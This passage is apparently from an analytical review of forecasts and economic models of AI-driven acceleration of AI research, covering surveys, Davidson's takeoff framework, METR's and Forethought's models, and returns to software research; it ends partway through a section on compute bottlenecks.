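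In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the test was small. A reader commented that 33% meant five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three.

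The pattern also appears in older forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the same institute, evaluates 38 predictions that came due by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. That record gives no reason to trust the pilot's 20% over its 8%, but it suggests both could be too low.

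People who predict AI's test scores well may not predict takeoff well. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions for that year from 421 people, and the medians were mostly close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about whether AI that achieves them will speed up research.

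Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. METR's November assessment of Anthropic put the pace of progress at about 2x, with a range of 1.3x to 3x, so the two ranges meet only at 1.3x.

Greenblatt had doubted Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity. In an informal survey in February 2026, the median respondent claimed a 2x gain from Claude Opus 4.6, and the average reported gain from a later model, Mythos, was 4x. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites Greenblatt's own estimate of about 1.6x. A 1.6x labour uplift converts to only about 1.13x overall, close to the bottom of Greenblatt's forecast.

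There were good reasons for the doubt. Todd points to an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) also found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. By November, however, staff were informally reporting about 12x, and Cotra calculated that doubling overall progress would require a labour uplift of roughly 10x. Cotra calls the 10x figure very uncertain, and it does not show that the earlier 4x was right, but it is much closer to the staff's latest reports than to 1.6x.

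Greenblatt had also written, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that believing the 4x figure would move the median forecast for an automated coder from four years away to perhaps 1.3 years. This is a rare case of a forecaster deciding in advance how much a particular speedup should change a forecast.

Lifland and colleagues were also surprised, calling the AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected". Mowshowitz thought it should not have been a surprise, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x.

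METR's 2x figure describes only one company and does not yet show whether the pilot's event will happen. The measurement METR published to support it is an index of benchmark scores rather than effective compute, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, also differs from the pilot's. If progress in that period was already 1.5 times as fast as between 2018 and 2024 (again only an illustration), doubling it would amount to 3x on the pilot's scale. An acceleration that began in October 2025 would complete the required two years in October 2027.

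## Models based on the share of research tasks automated

Some economic growth models derive the speedup from the share of research tasks that AI can do, whereas surveys ask forecasters to judge it directly. In these models, people still do the remaining tasks, so the speedup also depends on how much those tasks limit overall progress.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Tom Davidson developed the Full Takeoff Model in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson's takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include all the work a person could in principle do remotely, and each task is weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably hand it over within a year and there is enough computing power to replace everyone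 who does it. Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after takeoff ends.

The model describes a feedback loop. Better software, better chips and more spending all increase the effective compute of the largest training run. More effective compute produces AI that can do more tasks. That AI speeds up software and chip research and makes the whole economy richer, which raises spending on the next training run. Effective compute also determines how many copies of the AI can work on each task. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three versions of the same production function, one each for software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy.

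The speed of takeoff depends heavily on how much harder it is to automate all tasks than a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, but he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more increases of that size might be enough to go from automating a fifth of tasks to automating all of them, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. A rough extrapolation from brain size and IQ in humans suggests a factor of only about 100.

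With best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does not help with research or the economy, and about 5 years if it does. In Davidson's 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, the median takeoff was 2.9 years for tasks in the whole economy (80% interval 0.8 to 12.5) and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research (1.6 to 14.6). The economy's takeoff is shorter because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. In that case, AI already does most AI research by the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks, and it can do the rest soon after.

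The simulations also show how fast software improves as full automation approaches. The last column compares each pace with the pace ten years before full automation.

| Time before AI can do all cognitive tasks | Median doubling time of software efficiency | Relative pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 years | 1x |
| 5 years | 2.4 years | 1.2x |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4x |
| 1 year | 0.2 years | about 15x |

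By this measure, a software speedup of 1.5x comes two to five years before full automation of the economy's cognitive tasks. Speedups of 3x and 10x both come one to two years before it. AI's own contribution is somewhat smaller than these ratios, because Davidson also assumes that companies hire researchers faster once AI's economic potential becomes clear.

The order of events in this framework is more useful than its dates. Davidson's median year for full automation was 2043, but he assumed that software efficiency would initially double every two and a half years. He called that assumption conservative, and the later estimates of a 3x or 4x yearly gain imply a doubling every six to eight months. The framework also leaves out training data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for most software progress.

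### When AI becomes the main source of research effort

AI can contribute to research long before it becomes the main reason that research effort is growing. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of the 2023 work, Davidson estimates when that happens using a simplified formula:

research effort = human labour^(1−f) × AI labour^f

The growth rate of research effort is a weighted average of the growth rates of human and AI labour, where AI's weight is f, the share of tasks it does. Davidson assumes that human research effort grows by about 25% a year and that the effective compute available to run AIs grows by about 100%. AI's contribution is therefore about f times 100%, which reaches 25% a year when f is one quarter.

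Davidson thinks a more realistic figure is about 35%, because the formula ignores some of the ways unautomated tasks hold back the rest. A company speeds up its research mainly by hiring until that share of tasks is automated, after which the loop in which better software supplies more AI labour has a larger effect. Passing this threshold is not enough to make progress feed on itself without further growth in computing power.

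### From a share of tasks to a speedup

The simplest way to turn a share of tasks into a speedup is Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks almost instantly and people move to the rest. The speedup is then

speedup = 1/(1−f)

If AI takes over half the research tasks, people can do twice as much work on each remaining task, and research goes twice as fast. This calculation assumes that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all.

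In practice, extra work on one task can often make up for less on another. A team with unlimited programming help might, for example, test ten ideas instead of spending weeks deciding which one is best. Economists represent this with a CES function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution):

research labour = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here x is the amount of work done on each task, and the exponent ρ determines how easily tasks substitute for one another. When ρ is zero, the function is Cobb-Douglas. More negative values mean tighter bottlenecks, and the function becomes Amdahl's law as ρ approaches minus infinity.

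Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5. Suppose people do one unit of work on every task, and AI then takes over half the tasks and does a practically unlimited amount of each. With an exponent of −0.5, those tasks add almost nothing to the sum, since one divided by the square root of a huge number is close to zero. People now do two units of work on each remaining task, and each of these adds 1/√2, or about 0.71. The average over all tasks is about 0.35, and raising it to the power −2 gives 8. Research labour is therefore eight times its original level, compared with twice under Amdahl's law.

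For any share f of tasks automated, the same steps multiply research effort by (1−f)^−3. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report uses this formula as an upper limit and Amdahl's law as a lower limit. Between these limits, automating 20% of tasks multiplies research effort by 1.2 to 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to about 60.

The upper limit requires AI labour to be almost free. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives the same kind of function for any field of research but includes the cost of AI. The speedup then depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how cost-effective it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. With Davidson's exponent, a fixed research budget and AI able to do half the tasks, there is no speedup if AI costs as much as people for the same output. Research goes 2.4x as fast if AI is 8 times as cost-effective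 as people, and 6x as fast if it is 1,000 times as cost-effective. Beyond that, improving AI at tasks it already does adds little, and most of the remaining gain has to come from automating new ones.

These formulas give multiples of research labour. Research also needs computing power for experiments. Davidson's full model represents this need as a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. The table therefore uses the earlier conversions, in which the labour multiple is the square of the software speedup and software supplies half of overall progress.

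| Reported figure | Labour uplift needed | Tasks automated under Amdahl's law | Tasks automated under CES (ρ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift of 1.5x | 1.5x | 33% | 13% |
| Labour uplift of 3x | 3x | 67% | 31% |
| Labour uplift of 10x | 10x | 90% | 54% |
| Software speedup of 1.5x | 2.25x | 56% | 24% |
| Software speedup of 3x | 9x | 89% | 52% |
| Software speedup of 10x | 100x | 99% | 78% |
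| Overall speedup of 1.5x | 4x | 75% | 37% |
| Overall speedup of 3x | 25x | 96% | 66% |
| Overall speedup of 10x | 361x | 99.7% | 86% |

A company that reports a 3x speedup could have automated 31% of its research tasks or 96%, depending on what it measured and how well tasks substitute for one another. Changing only the substitution parameter, ρ, can lower the share needed for a 10x labour uplift from 90% to 54%. At ρ = −2, which the larger AI Futures Model uses for coding, the share is 78%. Davidson describes the evidence on bottlenecks as only weakly relevant, so none of these values of ρ has much support from data.

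The table also shows only the immediate effect of automation. Davidson warns that the formula could greatly overstate the speedup if takeoff is long, because ideas get harder to find.

### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 METR research note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, presents a model that deliberately uses Amdahl's law. Kwa wanted it to be easier to understand than the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, and to lean towards slower progress. Kwa's model has eight parameters, allows no substitution between tasks, and never reaches full automation.

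The pace of software progress in the model depends on three things:

pace = (human labour/(1−f))^α × compute^ζ × software efficiency^(−β)

The first term is Amdahl's law, since dividing human labour by 1−f gives the labour uplift. The powers α and ζ set how much labour and computing power matter, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped logistic curve, which flattens as it nears 100%. Kwa reasons that once AI does more than half the work, each further step in capability should automate a constant fraction of what is left.

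Kwa guessed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026, which corresponds to a labour uplift of 1.33x to 2x. In the median simulation, the share AI can do passes 99% in 2032. In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

The logistic curve can be used to estimate how far apart the three speedups are. Kwa assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. The table uses the middle of the underlying parameter's range. Its last column assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, the product of Kwa's early-2026 rates of 5x for software and 2.6x for computing power.

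| Change in labour uplift | Change in share automated | Growth in effective compute needed | Time at early-2026 growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x to 3x | 33% to 67% | about 50x | 1.5 years |
| 3x to 10x | 67% to 90% | about 70x | 1.7 years |
| 10x to 100x | 90% to 99% | about 900x | 2.7 years |

A company with a 1.5x labour uplift at the start of 2026 would thus reach 3x in mid-2027, 10x in early 2029 and 99% automation around the end of 2031. This is close to Kwa's simulated median, even though the simulations let software progress speed up and growth in computing power slow down. These dates are very uncertain. Across Kwa's range, the step from 1.5x to 3x requires from 8 to about 340 times as much effective compute.

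Software speedups of the same size are much further off in this model, because Kwa gives labour little weight compared with computing power. The midpoints of the ranges imply a power α of about 0.21, whereas the square rule uses one-half. A 10x labour uplift therefore speeds up software progress by only 1.6x, and 99% automation by only 2.6x. A software speedup of 1.5x would require AI to do about 85% of research tasks, and 3x would require more than 99%. Most of the growth in research output by 2035 comes from the computing power Kwa expects companies to add. But changing labour's weight hardly moves the date of 99% automation, because labour and computing power both grow quickly, labour through automation and computing power through company spending. The two parameters that matter most are β and the steepness of the logistic curve.

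Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless AI progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. The argument is strongest as a check on more complicated models, because it reaches an early date without full automation or a separate gain from better research taste. But the note took about 15 hours to write, and its parameters are educated guesses. Testing the model against past data would not help much, because AI did little AI research before 2025.

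### GATE and the role of investment

Davidson sets the growth of investment by hand, and Kwa takes the growth of labour and computing power as given, so neither explains why companies would spend as much on AI as their models assume. Epoch AI's model, described in *GATE* (2025), calculates investment by having an imaginary planner divide the world's output between consumption, computing hardware, research and other capital to maximise consumption over time.

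Epoch AI describes an automation feedback loop in which investment pays for more effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output and makes further investment worthwhile. Some frictions slow the loop. Building computing capacity quickly is disproportionately expensive because factories and equipment take time to expand. About 30% of existing hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

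In *GATE*, software efficiency improves with the money invested in software research, raised to a power λ, and improvement gets harder as the technology advances. The model does not distinguish between the human researchers and the AI labour this money pays for. AI that learns to do more research tasks adds directly to research effort in Davidson's framework, but in *GATE* it must first raise the economy's output, and the planner must then spend more of that output on software research. This makes the feedback from automation to software progress weaker in *GATE*, though users can partly correct for it by raising λ to represent research that depends less on people.

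*GATE* has no separate measure of how much AI speeds up research, so the three speedups don't correspond to particular points in the model. It can only show how much more investment a faster pace of software progress would require. If λ were one-half, for example, a 1.5x pace would take 2.25 times the investment, 3x would take nine times and 10x would take 100 times. Progress could speed up this way even if AI had not automated any research. The model is more useful for asking whether the economy could pay for a rapid takeoff than for interpreting a speedup measured inside one company.

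### The last tasks

When AI does 90% of research tasks, the remaining distance to full automation depends on how much harder the last 10% are, and the models differ greatly on this.

In *GATE*, once automation is under way, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same share of all tasks. If the tasks in Davidson's 10,000-fold gap were spread this way, each tenfold increase would automate another 20% of all tasks. Going from 90% to 100% would then take only about a threefold increase in effective compute, or less than six months at Kwa's early-2026 growth rates. In METR's model, going from 90% to 99% takes about a 900-fold increase and nearly three years, and automation never reaches 100%.

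In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson argues that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would greatly speed up AI research and attract more investment, so the remaining tasks would soon be automated too. Davidson had previously worried more that a small remainder of unautomated tasks would limit AI's impact. The argument is plausible if the last tasks are only somewhat harder, but weaker if they are hard for a different reason. The essay lists features that make a task easier for AI, such as plentiful training data, easily checked answers and mistakes that do little damage. The last research tasks will probably lack these features, and more computing power may not supply them.

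There is little evidence for either shape. Kwa chose the logistic curve mainly for its simplicity, and Davidson describes the method used to fill in the shares between 20% and 100% as "pretty hacky". The uncertainty matters most for a 10x labour uplift, which under Amdahl's law could come a few months or many years before full automation. If tasks substitute for one another as well as Davidson guesses, AI has automated only about 54% of tasks at 10x. If tasks are also spread evenly, full automation would then require about 200 times as much effective compute, or roughly two more years at the same growth rates.

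Where 1.5x and 3x fall depends less on the last tasks to be automated. At a labour uplift of 1.5x, people still do at least two-thirds of the research, and with some substitution this uplift can come before the 20% automation that Davidson uses as the start of takeoff. At 3x, AI does between a third and two-thirds of the tasks. This is close to the 25% to 35% at which Davidson estimates that AI overtakes hiring as the main source of growth in research effort.

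### Why the share is hard to observe

Davidson concedes that most of the quantities in the model, including the share of tasks automated, have no straightforward measure. Measuring the share requires a fixed list of tasks, but research keeps creating new ones, and using AI adds others, such as checking its output. Whether AI can do a task may also depend on the cost, or on whether AI already does adjacent tasks.

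The automated share also depends on when the tasks are weighted by researchers' time. If programming once took half of that time and AI now does all of it, AI has automated half of the original work. Yet programming would not appear in a survey of how researchers spend their time today, so the survey would suggest that people still do everything.

Spending on AI is easier to observe than the share of tasks automated, but it gives only a minimum for that share. In Jones's model, machines' share of a research budget can never exceed their share of tasks, and it shrinks as they become cheaper. With Davidson's exponent, a company whose AI did half of all research tasks at a thousandth of the human cost would spend about 9% of its research budget on AI.

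METR suggests several ways to estimate the share of research tasks automated. Researchers could examine records of AI agents at work and judge how hard the tasks were and whether the agents succeeded. They could also estimate how much AI speeds people up, either by running randomised trials or by asking employees, and then use Amdahl's law to convert this labour uplift into a share. A share calculated this way adds no information beyond the uplift itself, and it will be inaccurate if the law doesn't hold.

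The uplift may be easier to estimate than the share of tasks automated. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* considers a company whose researchers produce eight times as much code as before. It finds an overall uplift of about 2.8x, almost regardless of how well coding substitutes for other research work. If coding substitutes poorly, researchers spend less of their time on it, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive. But the extra code is also worth less, because other work limits research progress, and the two effects nearly cancel. The calculation treats all code as equally valuable, so a large amount of low-value code would inflate the result. Even an uplift of exactly 2.8x would imply different shares of tasks automated, 65% under Amdahl's law and 29% with Davidson's exponent.

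## Models of self-sustaining software progress

Once AI can do every research task, further automation can't speed up research. If computing power is also fixed, any more acceleration has to come from better software supplying more research labour. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Eth and Davidson argued that this feedback could be enough to keep progress accelerating. A second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), simulates how fast and how far progress would go.

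The results of both papers depend on r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Davidson and Houlden measure software by the research labour a company can get from its computers. Software doubles when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI becomes faster or more capable by an equally useful amount. They assume that software, measured this way, has recently doubled every three months, twice as often as training efficiency.

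### Why the threshold is r = 1

Suppose AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed. When software doubles, the company has twice as much research labour, but the next doubling is also harder to achieve. By the definition of r, each doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so it requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before. Twice the labour is available to do that work, which gives

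new pace = old pace × 2 / 2^(1/r) = old pace × 2^(1 − 1/r)

At r = 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much work as the last, but the labour available also doubles, so software keeps growing at a steady exponential rate. At r = 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work as the last, so twice the labour finishes it sooner and progress accelerates. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work, so progress slows down even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

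The table applies this formula to a company that has just automated all its research and has a software speedup of 10x. The last column assumes that software doubled every three months before AI began to help, so the first doubling takes about nine days.

| r | Work per doubling, relative to the one before | Software speedup after ten doublings | Time taken by the ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
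| 0.7 | 2.7x | 0.5x | 16 months |
| 1 | 2x | 10x | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8x | 32x | 2 months |
| 2 | 1.4x | 320x | 1 month |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times better in every row. At r = 0.7, the company ends up with 1,000 times its initial research labour, but the next doubling takes about 20,000 times as much work as the first. Progress is then half as fast as it was before AI helped at all.

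All four companies would have reported the same 10x speedup on the first day. A speedup measures how fast research is going but doesn't show the value of r, which determines whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If full automation instead brought a 3x speedup, this would be about 0.15x after ten doublings at r = 0.7 and about 10x at r = 1.2.

### How quickly the outcomes diverge

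The example exaggerates how fast the pace changes, because it assumes that twice the research labour makes research twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden use a smaller effect. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and experiments still need computing power, so a doubling of labour multiplies the pace by only 2^p, with a median p of 0.3. The formula becomes

new pace = old pace × 2^(p × (1 − 1/r))

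The threshold is still r = 1, but the pace changes more slowly on either side of it. At r = 1.2, twice the labour speeds up research by 23%, but the next doubling is harder, which cancels nearly all of the gain and leaves a net acceleration of about 3.5% per doubling. Over ten doublings, a 10x speedup falls to about 4x at r = 0.7 but rises to about 14x at r = 1.2 and 28x at r = 2.

The value of p also affects how soon a company could tell these cases apart. In the simple version, the speedup one month after a 10x start would be about 5x at r = 0.7 and 16x at r = 1.2. With p at 0.3, it would be about 8x and 11x. Current estimates of research speedups are too imprecise to distinguish 8x from 11x reliably, so a company might need several months of measurements to learn whether its progress was self-sustaining.

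### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation from the scenario in Forethought's interviews, in which 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast replace each researcher. They assume that computing power then stays constant and that nobody pauses the research to check that it is safe. They run the model many times, drawing each input from a range.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
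|---|---|---|---|
| Initial software speedup from full automation | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden set the median initial speedup at 8x, lower than most of the estimates they drew on. They derived 10x and 28x from Forethought's interviews, 21x from AI 2027's Slack poll and 15x from a simple economic formula. They chose a lower figure partly because earlier, less capable AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

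Given the range for r, the chance that progress accelerates after full automation is about 60%. There is roughly a one-in-four chance that r is below 0.7 and the same chance that it is above 2, so the outcomes in the ten-doublings example are not extreme cases.

The third input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's learning up to the age of 30 takes about 10^24 calculations, and suppose that training the first AI to automate research takes 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient. They also guess how far an ideal learner could surpass a human one. For example, it could study only relevant material, from better teachers, for the equivalent of thousands of years. In total they allow for 6 to 16 factors of ten of improvement, each equal to about a year of AI progress at the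 recent rate. As software approaches the limit, r falls steadily to zero.

The results measure total AI progress, half of which usually comes from software. With computing power fixed, software has to provide all of it, so making three years' worth of AI progress in one year requires an average software speedup of 6x, and making ten years' worth requires 20x.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
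|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3x faster and might be more than 10x faster, but would not be 30x faster without a major change in how AI works. At 3x, one year would bring three years of progress at the normal pace, which is the time that separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. By Davidson and Houlden's rough comparison, AI 2027's median scenario is faster than about 80% of their simulations.

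In a typical run, the initial speedup matters more than later acceleration. With every input at its median, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after about eight doublings, so the software speedup rises only from 8x to a little over 9x before it declines. The company still makes three years of progress in about ten months, mostly because research is already 8x as fast on the first day. Ten years of progress in one year, by contrast, usually requires both a high r and distant limits.

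In this model, a software speedup of 1.5x is below the whole simulated range for full automation, so people would still be doing part of the research. A 3x speedup probably also comes before full automation, which brings less than 3x in only about 15% of simulations. A 10x speedup could come before or after full automation, because full automation brings less than 10x in 58% of simulations. The simulation draws r independently of these speedups, so none of them is evidence about r.

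### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a kind of software improved with how fast the cumulative research effort behind it grew, though good records of both are hard to find. If efficiency doubled every year while cumulative effort doubled every two years, r would be 2.

Computer chess has the best data, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. Developers of the open-source chess program Stockfish test each proposed change by playing versions of the program against each other, and record how much stronger each accepted change makes it. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

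Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Its median estimates for all four were above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1, and each relied on a single average growth rate for efficiency and a count of published authors. Epoch AI's estimate for the US economy as a whole was only about 0.25, so software seems to offer unusually high returns, even if they are not high enough to make progress self-sustaining.

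These estimates do not directly measure the r in Forethought's model, which concerns AI that improves AI. Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers keep improving models after the main training run | 4 |
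| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers on which new methods might work | 1.7 |
| Returns decline before AI automates research | 1.2 |

Published estimates of r vary in large part because forecasters differ in which of these effects they include. Counting the gains in ability without the deductions gives an r of 4, about the value implied by AI 2027's median case. Davidson and Houlden also estimated r counting only gains in how efficiently an AI runs, and got a value between 1 and 2.

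Small changes to the adjustments can move r across the threshold. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 2, a value between the 1.7 or so suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 or so suggested by studies of human productivity. With the other adjustments unchanged, using 1.7 would give a final r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would give about 1.5. The deduction for larger computers is just as important, because it nearly halves the estimate and is based on a comparison between two measurements of progress in image recognition.

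More data of the same kind may not settle the question. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, some above 1 and some below, with very wide uncertainty. The estimate for language models used the number of published papers on language processing to measure research effort, which leaves out ideas from other areas of AI. If effort in those areas grew faster than the number of language processing papers, the true r is lower than the estimate.

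Past data also comes from a period when computers and software improved together. Epoch AI notes that they did so at similar rates, possibly because better hardware let researchers try more complex ideas. It therefore does not consider its results strong evidence that software progress could accelerate by itself. Epoch AI finds accelerating growth more likely if computing power also increases, but Forethought's simulation leaves out increases in computing power.

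### The condition before full automation

While people still do some of the research, r has to be higher than 1 for progress to sustain itself. In Davidson's task-based formula, where AI does a share f of research tasks, doubling AI labour without adding people multiplies research effort by only 2^f. In the simple version of the model, each doubling of software then multiplies the pace by 2^(f − 1/r), so progress accelerates only if

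f × r > 1

AI would have to do more than 83% of the research if r were 1.2, more than half if r were 2, and more than a quarter if r were 4. If AI did half the research and r were 1.2, each doubling of software would slow progress by about a fifth unless the company added people or computing power.

This calculation holds f constant, but better AI also takes over more tasks, which raises the speedup too. A company's speedup could climb from 1.5x to 3x to 10x this way even with r below 1, but progress would begin to slow once there was nothing left to automate. A speedup that has risen for a year is therefore stronger evidence of spreading automation than of a feedback loop that will last.

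*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition that covers both effects. It calls acceleration self-sustaining if AI capabilities can grow ever faster without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. The condition combines all the ways better algorithms affect the search for further improvements. Better algorithms usually slow the search directly, because the easiest ideas are found first, but they also produce more capable AI, which speeds the search up. Progress accelerates if the total effect of a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency is an increase of more than 1% in the rate at which researchers add to that efficiency.

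Under this definition, full automation is neither required nor sufficient. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it might not, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough or some other input ran short. AI that did only part of the research could also sustain an acceleration for a while if its contribution grew fast enough.

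Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to this point using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each one-point gain made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, they estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came out and is rising. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4x gain in productivity and 15% to 4x.

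A company can apply this test at any speedup, because the test depends on how much the speedup grows as AI improves. A company at 1.5x could therefore pass while one at 10x failed. If AI had already made research 1.5x as productive, a one-point gain would have to raise this to about 1.7x. The same gain would have to raise a 3x speedup to 3.45x and a 10x speedup to 11.5x.

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calculation behind the two percentages very loose and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fade, such as shortages of data or computing power, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better estimates would require companies to publish more, including how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

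### Are the returns high enough?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer and technologist Naam (2026) argues that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall, as their 9% would have to rise by only two-thirds. Naam expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with other technologies, but notes that maintaining the recent pace has required exponentially growing resources. On this view, companies may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing.

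That argument is persuasive about the past but less decisive about a company that has automated its research, because the loop gets stronger as AI does more of the work. In Davidson's task-based formula, AI's contribution to the loop is proportional to its share of tasks, so raising that share from 20% to 100% would make the contribution five times as large. Naam also wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, six weeks before METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. That estimate weakens the case that AI has had little effect on the pace of progress, but it doesn't establish whether the loop can sustain itself, since a 2x speedup is possible with r above or below 1. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

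Erdil and Barnett raised a different objection in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic progress. By that point, in the simple version of the model, a 10x speedup would have grown to about 15x at r = 1.2, or 32x at r = 2. One common reason to expect an early end is that research needs compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* therefore requires both high returns and AI labour that can substitute for this compute.

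Davidson and Houlden answer that rapid progress would probably last for several factors of ten, because software has so much room to improve. The two sides may be closer on acceleration than this suggests, because in Forethought's median case progress stops accelerating after about two factors of ten, then slows while remaining fast. They disagree more about how long progress stays fast, which depends on how far software is from its limits.

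That distance is the weakest of Forethought's inputs. Davidson and Houlden based it largely on asking people how much more efficient than the brain an AI could be. On the forum LessWrong, one of Forethought's authors agreed with a critic that the real uncertainty is far greater than the simulation allows, and added that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would presumably also add cases in which progress runs out sooner.

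Forethought's equations also treat improvement as continuous, as if each small advance immediately sped up the next. In practice, a company usually has to train a new model first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also published by Forethought, shows that this delay rules out the most extreme outcome the equations predict when r stays above 1, in which AI capabilities approach infinity by some date. That outcome requires each round of improvement to take less time than the last, with the duration shrinking towards zero. If the first round took two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. If every round took at least a month, at most 48 would fit.

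A minimum training time does not prevent acceleration, because each round of training can still bring a larger improvement than the last. When Davidson and Houlden changed their model so that some software progress is used to shorten training runs, the probabilities moved by no more than two percentage points. A minimum training time therefore matters more for claims of unlimited growth than for whether a 10x speedup rises to 30x or fades.

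## Estimates of how far computing power limits the speedup

In Forethought's simulation, extra research labour can speed up software progress without limit, even when a company gets no more computing power for experiments, though each doubling of labour helps only a little. If labour cannot replace experiments that easily, research has a maximum speed, and a software speedup of 3x or 10x might exceed it.

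### The ceiling when computing power is fixed

The CES function from the task-based models can describe such a limit if its inputs are research labour and experiment compute. Davidson uses it this way in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), giving the two inputs equal weight:

pace of software progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Set labour and compute to 1 today, which makes the pace 1 as well. Then let labour grow without limit while compute stays at 1. If ρ is negative, a huge number raised to the power ρ is close to zero, so the labour term vanishes and only the ½ for compute remains:

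maximum software speedup = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

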